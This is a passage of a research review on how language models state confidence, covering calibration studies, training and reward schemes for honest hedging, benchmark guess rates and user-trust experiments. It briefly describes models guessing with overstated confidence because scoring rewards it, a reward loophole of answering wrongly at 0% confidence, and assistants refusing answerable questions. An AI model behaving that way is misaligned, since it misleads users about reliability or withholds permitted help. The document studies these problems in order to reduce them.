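In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared different forms of stated confidence with accuracy. They used people's ratings to train a small model to turn hedges into numbers, and tested a range of newer models. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on two sets of factual questions. Lower calibration errors and higher discrimination scores (AUC) are better.

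| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, SimpleQA | Discrimination, SimpleQA | Calibration error, PopQA | Discrimination, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer's ordinary wording | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Wording after a request to hedge | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| A stated number | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Agreement over repeated answers | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

Asking for hedges improved every score for confidence expressed in words. On PopQA, numerical confidence separated right from wrong answers better than hedges did, but it was further from the true accuracy. Confidence estimated from repeated answers was the best calibrated on both datasets. The discrimination scores count "I don't know" as zero confidence, so part of a good score can come from declining to answer. The calibration errors exclude those cases.

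### What a model's hedges are worth

A model could use "probably" differently from people but still consistently, in which case a developer could work out what the word meant for that model and translate it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all its sentences containing that hedge.

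The average internal confidence behind each hedge was fairly stable within one set of questions but changed between sets. For GPT-5, using a hedge's average from part of a set to predict the confidence behind new sentences gave an error of 11 percentage points when the sentences came from the same set and 26 points when they came from a different one. So someone who had learned what "probably" meant in GPT-5's answers about history couldn't safely apply that to its answers about medicine.

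Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a consistent order, but this was partly because the ranking included flat statements. For Qwen3 32B, the correlation between rankings on different sets of questions was 0.88 with flat statements and 0.27 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Of the five models whose results Liu and Cohan highlight, only the small Qwen3 1.7B kept a consistent ranking without flat statements. For most of the five, the presence of a hedge is more informative than its wording.

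Duan and colleagues studied what a model's hedges imply about whether its answers are right. They first scored the model's answers using a table of the numbers people attach to 115 phrases. For GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, this table was worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.41. Fitting a new table to the model's own record of right and wrong answers raised the score to about 0.6.

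| Phrase | Value people give it | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers to science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The fitted values suggest that GPT-4o's answers were more likely to be right when introduced with "I think" than when called "very likely". But the exact numbers are not very reliable. The value for "likely" implies that GPT-4o was wrong every time it used the word, which is surely false, and three different phrases share the value 0.355, which suggests that some values are based on very few answers. Duan and colleagues warn that rare phrases give unstable results. The idea may still be useful, because software could use such a table to replace the hedge in an answer with a number.

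An assistant can express uncertainty more accurately in words than in percentages or scores. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. When asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should express doubt, because it could also be in the red one. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such puzzles when it answered in words, in 27% when it had the option of "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

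The rating question may have exaggerated the problem, since a model could give a 5 to mean it was completely sure the puzzle had no definite answer. The researchers also examined the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity linked to particular outputs. The model seemed to express certainty by default, and to say "might" or "could" only when a small group of features overrode that default. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain answers given in words and 30 of 82 cases where the model should have answered "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 numerical ratings. The study tested one small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, so larger models may work differently.

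### How well calibrated are the models of 2026?

Tests of this year's models give conflicting results, even for the same model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its accuracy, though the model was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. But in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Most of the slightly older models in that study were overconfident, by up to 29 points.

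An assistant's overconfidence seems to depend more on the task than on the model. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a text contains made-up claims. Among the group labeled decision models, the set of texts accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model for 15%. Two GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than that group. Users can't correct for overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount from an assistant's stated confidence, because the right adjustment differs between kinds of questions.

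More capable models don't always give better confidence figures. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 200 private questions to 15 models. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, and two models did better than the human tester. But the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six leading models on an unusual task, identifying which of several answers a 17-year-old had written. For five of the six, stated confidence either was no guide to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

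### Teaching a model to hedge

The easiest remedy is a better instruction, which the developer places before every conversation while the user asks questions as usual. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues had one model write such instructions for another. The instructions described the second model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave it examples of hedges for different levels of confidence. The table shows the faithfulness scores on PopQA, including those for a version with the examples but without the description.

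| Model | Simple request to express uncertainty | Examples of hedges only | Examples and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

At least half of each model's gain came from the examples, though Liu and colleagues stress the description of self-awareness. Accuracy hardly changed, and people preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons. Liu and Cohan later tried a similar instruction on four models. It didn't make the meaning of each hedge more consistent, and the levels of internal confidence behind different hedges became harder to tell apart.

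Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, can teach a model to hedge in line with its internal confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each of 5,654 questions ten times. They compared each answer with the other nine to measure the model's internal confidence in it, looked up a matching hedge, and had another model work the hedge into the sentence. They then trained the original model on the results without showing it which answers were correct.

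In the tablet example, each "with food" answer agrees with five of the other nine, or 56%. The researchers' scale labels anything above 55% and up to 70% "likely". Each "empty stomach" answer agrees with three of the other nine, or 33%, which the scale labels "somewhat doubtful". The model would learn to give both answers about as often as before, each with its own hedge.

This raised the faithfulness scores of three small models from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79. For the largest, the improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. But the trained model's sentences can be odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. A reader would take this as a denial, but the model was offering Elsley as its best guess, so "I don't know" would be clearer.

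Both remedies match wording to internal confidence, so neither helps when a model is consistently wrong. An assistant that always mixes up two tablets, for example, would learn to say it is certain of the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues found only weak to moderate links between how faithfully a model's wording reflects its internal confidence and how well that confidence matches its accuracy.

### Rewarding honest confidence

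Training can also target accuracy directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, notes that calibration can get worse after such training. It cites Damani and colleagues, who add a penalty for misjudged confidence. If *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

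$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

Suppose the model's answer has a chance *p* of being right. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% costs 0.40 on average and stating 60% costs 0.24. The first term in the reward matters too. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, that trick earns 0, while an honest attempt earns *p*² on average, so the model does best by finding the most probable answer and stating its true chance. Damani and colleagues found that this improved calibration without reducing accuracy, on new kinds of questions as well as those used in training.

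In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues focused on what readers conclude from a whole passage. They first trained a model on passages containing statements of confidence, such as an estimated 30% chance that something is true. A simulated reader, itself a language model, then read each passage the model wrote and forecast the answers to related questions. Training rewarded the writing model more when those forecasts gave a high probability to the correct answers. In tests with simulated and human readers, forecasts based on its passages were better calibrated than forecasts based on passages from models trained only to be factual, and about as accurate.

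Of these methods, this one comes closest to what the woman with arthritis needs, because it evaluates an answer by what the reader comes to believe. But a simulated reader may interpret "likely" more consistently than real readers do.

### How often leading models guess

Declining to answer is the clearest way to express doubt. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do so with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" takes the questions a model didn't get right and asks how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know:

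$$\text{guess rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{declined}}$$

The table combines Artificial Analysis' current results, in *All evaluations*, with two of its articles from autumn 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
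| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The guess rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. It also doesn't measure how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

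The guess rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, for a guess rate of 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still gets 10 wrong but declines only 10, so its guess rate doubles to 50%. Users should therefore consider accuracy along with the guess rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%.

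Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score from −100 to 100 that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they were right only slightly more often than they were wrong. A model that gets 79% right would score at least 58, because at most 21% of its answers could be wrong. The firm has since revised the questions, but the revision alone is unlikely to explain a gain of that size.

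### Why scoring encourages guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a model gets a higher score on average by always guessing, because even a 5% chance of a point is better than none. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses more, and a model rewarded the same way in training will learn to guess.

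A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and declining costs nothing, a guess with a chance *p* of being right is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. Guessing pays only when

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three, when it is more than 75% sure. A developer could set the penalty much higher for questions about dangerous drug interactions. The method works only if the model's internal confidence is accurate enough to distinguish a 40% chance of being right from an 80% one.

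Rankings have begun to give credit for not hallucinating, though accuracy still counts for more. In version 5 of its overall index, Artificial Analysis (2026) weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and not hallucinating at 5%.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Its 2025 editions roughly rank the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under the spec, the model should express uncertainty when this would affect what the user does, and take particular care when the stakes are high.

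This ranking conflicts with the usual way of scoring tests, which treats the last three outcomes as equally bad. It also doesn't settle the hardest decision, which is whether a model that is 60% sure should give a hedged answer or none. A hedged answer ranks above no answer if it is right and below it if it is wrong, so the choice requires some idea of how much worse a wrong answer would be.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is less specific. It asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and it describes good professionals as honest about how sure they are of their conclusions and aware of the limits of their expertise. By that standard, if Claude's answers about taking the tablet with food agreed only six times in ten, it should tell the woman that it isn't sure and that the leaflet in the box will have the answer, rather than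 simply write "Take it with food".

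## How do users respond when an assistant says how sure it is?

An assistant's statement that it is "fairly confident" may change how much the woman with arthritis trusts the answer, whether she acts on it, and whether she makes a good decision. Most experiments measure only one or two of these, and a phrase can change one without changing the others.

Often an assistant doesn't say how sure it is, so users have to guess from the writing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. The researchers gave 301 American adults 40 questions each, with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The questions were multiple-choice exam questions or trivia. Participants couldn't see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers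 calculated from the probabilities it assigned. The table compares that confidence with the participants' estimates. The last row for each measure comes from a later step, in which the wording matched the internal confidence.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of the model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error of readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
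| Calibration error of readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination of the model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination of readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination of readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap was about 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM2 and 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. The discrimination gap was large for all three. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5.

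The choice of questions accounts for some of the readers' overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the model's internal confidence ranged from low to high, so the experiment contained more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 85% of a larger sample of trivia but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. Someone who expected 85% accuracy would look overconfident here even if they were right about the model's usual performance. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because knowing a model's average accuracy doesn't help with that.

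Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A second set of experiments compared long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words), and single sentences of about nine words that gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentences. The effect of length could matter for worried patients, because the chatbots that Jackson and colleagues tested wrote much longer replies to anxious questions.

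All three models are old, and newer ones write differently, so the experiments are better evidence of how people read explanations than of how large the gap is today.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

In those later experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates rose as the wording became more confident. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant that expresses its confidence accurately by keeping only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match for internal confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" for 65% to 75%, and "sure" for anything higher.

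This matching produced the improvements in the table. With GPT-4o mini, readers were even better calibrated than the model's internal confidence. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the results. For GPT-3.5, averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers' calibration error was 0.203 and their discrimination was 0.649, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

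The exact phrase an assistant uses to say how sure it is can greatly affect how often people rely on its answer. Zhou and colleagues measured this reliance for different phrases in a simulated trivia task.

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
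| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "sure" is too large to be chance. If an assistant says "I'm not sure, maybe it's" before answers that are right 60% of the time, people who respond as these participants did will reject nearly all of those answers.

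In the trivia task, people had little information to judge by except the phrase. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in fuller answers by having 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

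Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. One plausible reason is that they don't make clear who or what is uncertain. If the woman reads "it's not clear whether this tablet is safe with aspirin", she may conclude that doctors don't know, when it is the assistant that doesn't know. "I'm not sure" makes clear that the assistant is the one in doubt, which gives her a reason to look elsewhere.

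Microsoft has since included first-person hedges, such as "I am 60% confident that...", in its design guidance. It warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

Hedges seem to have much smaller effects in everyday use. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with real chatbots. When the chatbot had made a checkable claim, 28.7% of replies questioned it, by asking for evidence or confirmation ("checking") or by disputing the answer ("challenging"). The ratio of checking to accepting replies was 10% higher after answers with uncertain wording than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting replies was 4% higher.

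These are associations, so the hedge may not have caused the extra checking. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, where users would doubt the answer anyway. The records also don't show whether users checked a leaflet or another website, so some people whom the researchers counted as accepting an answer may have looked it up. In conversations about technical problems, users checked slightly more and challenged less when the chatbot hedged. This is a sensible response to doubt, since someone fixing a computer can test the advice or ask a further question.

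### What does "85% confident" mean?

A percentage is less vague than "fairly sure", but users may not know what it measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular users of AI tools, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of a chat about a drug's side effects. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". But they interpreted the percentages differently, and several switched between interpretations during the interview.

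Suppose an assistant writes 20 statements about the arthritis tablet and adds "85% confident".

| What the user thinks "85% confident" means | What the user would conclude |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | There is a 15% chance that the answer is wrong |
| The share of the answer that is right | 17 statements are right and 3 are wrong |
| The share of the answer that comes from its source | 17 statements come from the source and 3 don't |
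| A sign that the assistant has already checked | There is no need to check |

The last interpretation is the most dangerous. One interviewee said that if the chatbot was very confident, it must have verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Eight young people are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but their answers show that an assistant should put its percentage in a full sentence, such as "I get about 85 in 100 questions like this right". An assistant can say this only if someone has measured how often it answers such questions correctly.

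Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. For health questions, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 42% for games and entertainment. But asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave. About 95% said they checked answers at least sometimes but not always, though people may overstate how often they check.

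For the final study, 5,151 American adults each looked at one screenshot of a chat for at least 30 seconds. It was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answer about the drug gave five times the correct starting dose. Some participants saw only the answer. The others also saw one of five additions:

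- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt

Participants rated the accuracy of a chatbot's answers from 1 to 5. Answers with a sign of high confidence averaged 3.77 and those with a sign of low confidence averaged 3.62, a very small difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Participants also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63 on average.

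The differences between formats were also small. Labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, even though most interviewees had preferred percentages. People felt better informed by sources paired with a confident or doubtful sentence than by the speech bubble. In many comparisons, showing none of these formats did about as well.

People rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, regardless of format. Warren and colleagues suggest that signs of confidence work less well for medical questions, but the effect of these signs on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics. The study also asked people to judge a picture of someone else's chat, not to make a decision themselves, and they might have paid more attention to "30% confident" if they had been about to take the drug.

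### Marking the doubtful part

A single percentage doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. The assistant may be sure that the tablet can cause bleeding but unsure about the dose. One of Warren's interviewees suggested that the chatbot highlight the parts that needed checking.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing users how uncertain an AI answer is. The analysis covered 192 Americans with degrees, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing one level of uncertainty for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own level of uncertainty.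 The fourth saw red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | no clear change | no clear change | 4.09 |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | no clear change | no clear change | 4.16 |

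Shading individual words to show uncertainty made people agree with the AI more often, when a warning should do the opposite. Perhaps they took the unshaded words as confirmed. The shading is also a poor guide to whether facts are right, because it comes from the probability of each word, which is sensitive to phrasing, so a wrong dose may be left unshaded.

The diagram of arguments led people to check answers less. One participant who saw it didn't verify the answer because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues think that people may have used the diagram to judge the answer instead of consulting other sources. This is risky because the same model then supplies both the answer and the estimate of its reliability. The group that saw the diagram was also the least confident in its own answers, so people can check less even when they feel less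 sure.

The three displays differed both in appearance and in how the researchers measured uncertainty. A plainer diagram or a better measure might have given different results, so the study can't establish that marking words is always worse than marking whole answers.

### A hedge has to be in the right place

An assistant that hedges every answer doesn't help users choose between them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much it matters which answers an assistant hedges. They used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system must pick it out of 24 similar ones. The person can't normally see which piece the AI has chosen. The researchers had 210 people in the UK read recorded exchanges from the describer's side and say what they would do after each move.

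| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description, with hedges the researchers placed | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own doubt | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

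The original messages didn't help people spot errors, as they accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description helped even without a hedge, because people could see that the AI had chosen a different piece from the one they meant. Similarly, if the assistant includes the arthritis tablet's full name and strength in its answer, the woman could notice when it has confused her medicine with another.

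Poelitz and colleagues cut the acceptance of wrong moves much further by placing hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. No real assistant can do this, because it requires knowing which moves are wrong. When they placed the same hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, people accepted slightly fewer wrong moves than with the description alone but rejected many more right ones.

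On the moves in the puzzle experiment, the model's doubt separated right from wrong no better than chance, with a discrimination of 0.5. The internal confidence of the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested scored about 0.75 on factual questions, so hedges based on it should do better than those in the puzzle experiment. How much better is unknown, because no group in that experiment saw hedges of intermediate quality.

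The two conditions that best helped people tell right moves from wrong ones also made the AI seem least accurate. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the chance that it had picked the right piece at an average of 54 when they could see the board, 56 with the researchers' hedges, and 78 with the original messages. A company that chose between these designs by asking users how accurate the AI seemed would therefore tend to reject the most useful ones.

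### When the assistant declines to answer

People dislike refusals more than answers they suspect are wrong. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some of the AI's answers were correct and some were false, and most participants also received two or four refusals. Everyone rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

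Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. They could tell to some extent that the false answers were wrong, since they rated them about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones. But they still preferred false answers to "I'm unable to answer that question", which had an average satisfaction score of about 1.2.

Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare. When the AI refused two times in 18, saying that it had found too little information, or conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times in 18, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Even 1.91 is a low score, though none of the refusals offered a next step, such as asking a pharmacist.

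Participants rated an AI system's answers as no more accurate when it refused some questions than when it never refused, although an expert who sometimes says "I don't know" might seem more believable the rest of the time. Refusals lowered the system's overall rating only among people with a strong need for definite answers, who were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. An assistant that guessed more often to please them would expose them to errors they are less likely to notice.

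In real conversations, users showed more resistance after refusals than after hedges. Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of challenging to accepting replies was about twice as high after a refusal as after a hedge, and the ratio of checking to accepting replies was 83% higher. Some of those users may have been right to object, because assistants can refuse questions they could have answered.

Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who train models on human preferences could end up rewarding guesses. But their participants had nothing at stake. Someone deciding how many tablets to take might be more grateful for a refusal than someone rating answers in a survey.

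### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Experts and companies may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with official statistics. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

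| What participants read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as more uncertain, as it should, but didn't clearly reduce their trust in the number or its source. The verbal caveat reduced trust in the number by about three-quarters of a standard deviation and trust in the writers by about a quarter. The second experiment found the same result for trust in the number, but neither format reduced trust in the source.

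The caveat may have reduced trust partly because it was vague. People who read it thought the number was far more uncertain than people who saw the range did, although the two were meant to be equivalent. "Somewhat higher or lower" sets no limit on the error, so readers can imagine one of any size. It is reasonable for people to trust a number less if they believe it is very uncertain.

In the second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", but this did not significantly affect how uncertain the number seemed to readers. They may have been unable to judge whether a range was wide without knowing what is normal for unemployment figures. An assistant that gives the risk of bleeding as "1 to 15 in 10,000" should therefore add that this is a wide range.

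The four online experiments together included 4,249 people, and a further test on the BBC News website included 1,531. The researchers concluded that giving uncertainty as numbers had only a minor effect on trust overall. But a later paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, describes an experiment in which people trusted scientists in general less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number. It also reports that mild words such as "estimated" or "around" had no effect on trust.

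An average can hide opposite reactions among an assistant's users. In their earlier review, van der Bles and colleagues described studies in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast screening, a range around the benefit confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information, while women with more education were more accepting of it.

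These experiments tested official reports and scientists. An assistant differs because the user can often find out later that it was wrong, and may remember how sure it sounded. Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot's answer had been correct, then asked again how much they trusted it. Trust fell by 1.42 points on the 5-point scale after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one. Across all answers, trust fell by 0.57 when the chatbot had shown high confidence and by 0.41 when it had shown low confidence.

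Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are particularly damaging, and recommend leaning towards caution. One of their interviewees said that after such an error he would probably never use AI again. But high confidence had also raised trust before the error, so part of the larger fall may be the loss of that earlier gain. By the end, the kind of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust, but whether the answer was true had a very large effect. An assistant's errors therefore seem to reduce trust far more than its admissions of doubt do, at least when users discover the errors.

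### Trust, reliance and good decisions

More trust isn't necessarily better, and neither is less. What matters is whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. If a share *a* of an assistant's answers are right, and users accept a share *R* of the right ones and *W* of the wrong ones, then the share of good decisions is

$$aR+(1-a)(1-W)$$

A change in wording can lower *W* and still do harm if it lowers *R* as well. The puzzle experiment gives values for both. The AI in that experiment was right on about 36% of the moves, but the woman's assistant is right 8 times in 10, so the table also applies the same acceptance rates to an assistant as accurate as hers.

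| Message | Good decisions, AI right 36% of the time | Good decisions, AI right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 42% | 68% |
| Precise description | 56% | 71% |
| Description, researchers' hedges | 67% | 72% |
| Description, hedges from the model's doubt | 54% | 58% |

When the AI is usually wrong, well-placed hedges greatly improve decisions. When it is right 80% of the time, they add almost nothing to a clear description. In 100 answers, they would stop people from accepting about four wrong answers but lead them to reject about four more right ones. That could still be worthwhile for a drug question, where following wrong advice may be much worse than calling a pharmacist unnecessarily. Badly placed hedges would be worse than the original message, because there are many more right answers to reject. These calculations assume that people would accept the same shares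 of right and wrong answers from a better assistant, but they would probably learn to accept more.

People's reliance on an AI can also change when their trust in it doesn't. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, shading doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often, but they reported no more confidence in its answers than the group that saw no uncertainty. Their accuracy didn't improve either. It was 65.7% with no uncertainty, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with one level for the whole answer, with no significant differences. Measuring only trust would have missed the shading's effect on agreement, which might have looked like a success if accuracy hadn't been measured too.

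In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the model's wording to its internal confidence helped people recognise which answers were doubtful, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because they didn't know enough to find better ones. Participants judged the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then chose their own. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the model's answers.

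Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues that found the same problem. People accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it showed high confidence, but their decisions didn't improve, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. An assistant's doubt is most useful to someone who can act on it. If the assistant isn't sure whether the tablet is safe with aspirin, the woman can't work that out herself, but she can check the leaflet or ring her pharmacist.

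## How should an assistant warn of a danger?

The woman with arthritis could understand that 5 in 10,000 people who take her tablet have a bleed, and still not recognise a bleed when she has one. The probability helps her decide whether to start the tablet, but a warning also has to help her when something goes wrong. She must notice it among the other sentences, and it must state the harm, how bad and how likely it is, and what to do.

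The reply that called bleeding "rare" and "serious" gave the user a vague idea of how likely and severe it was, but no instructions. Many assistants show the line "AI can make mistakes" under every chat without specifying a harm or an action to take.

### Signal words, habituation and false alarms

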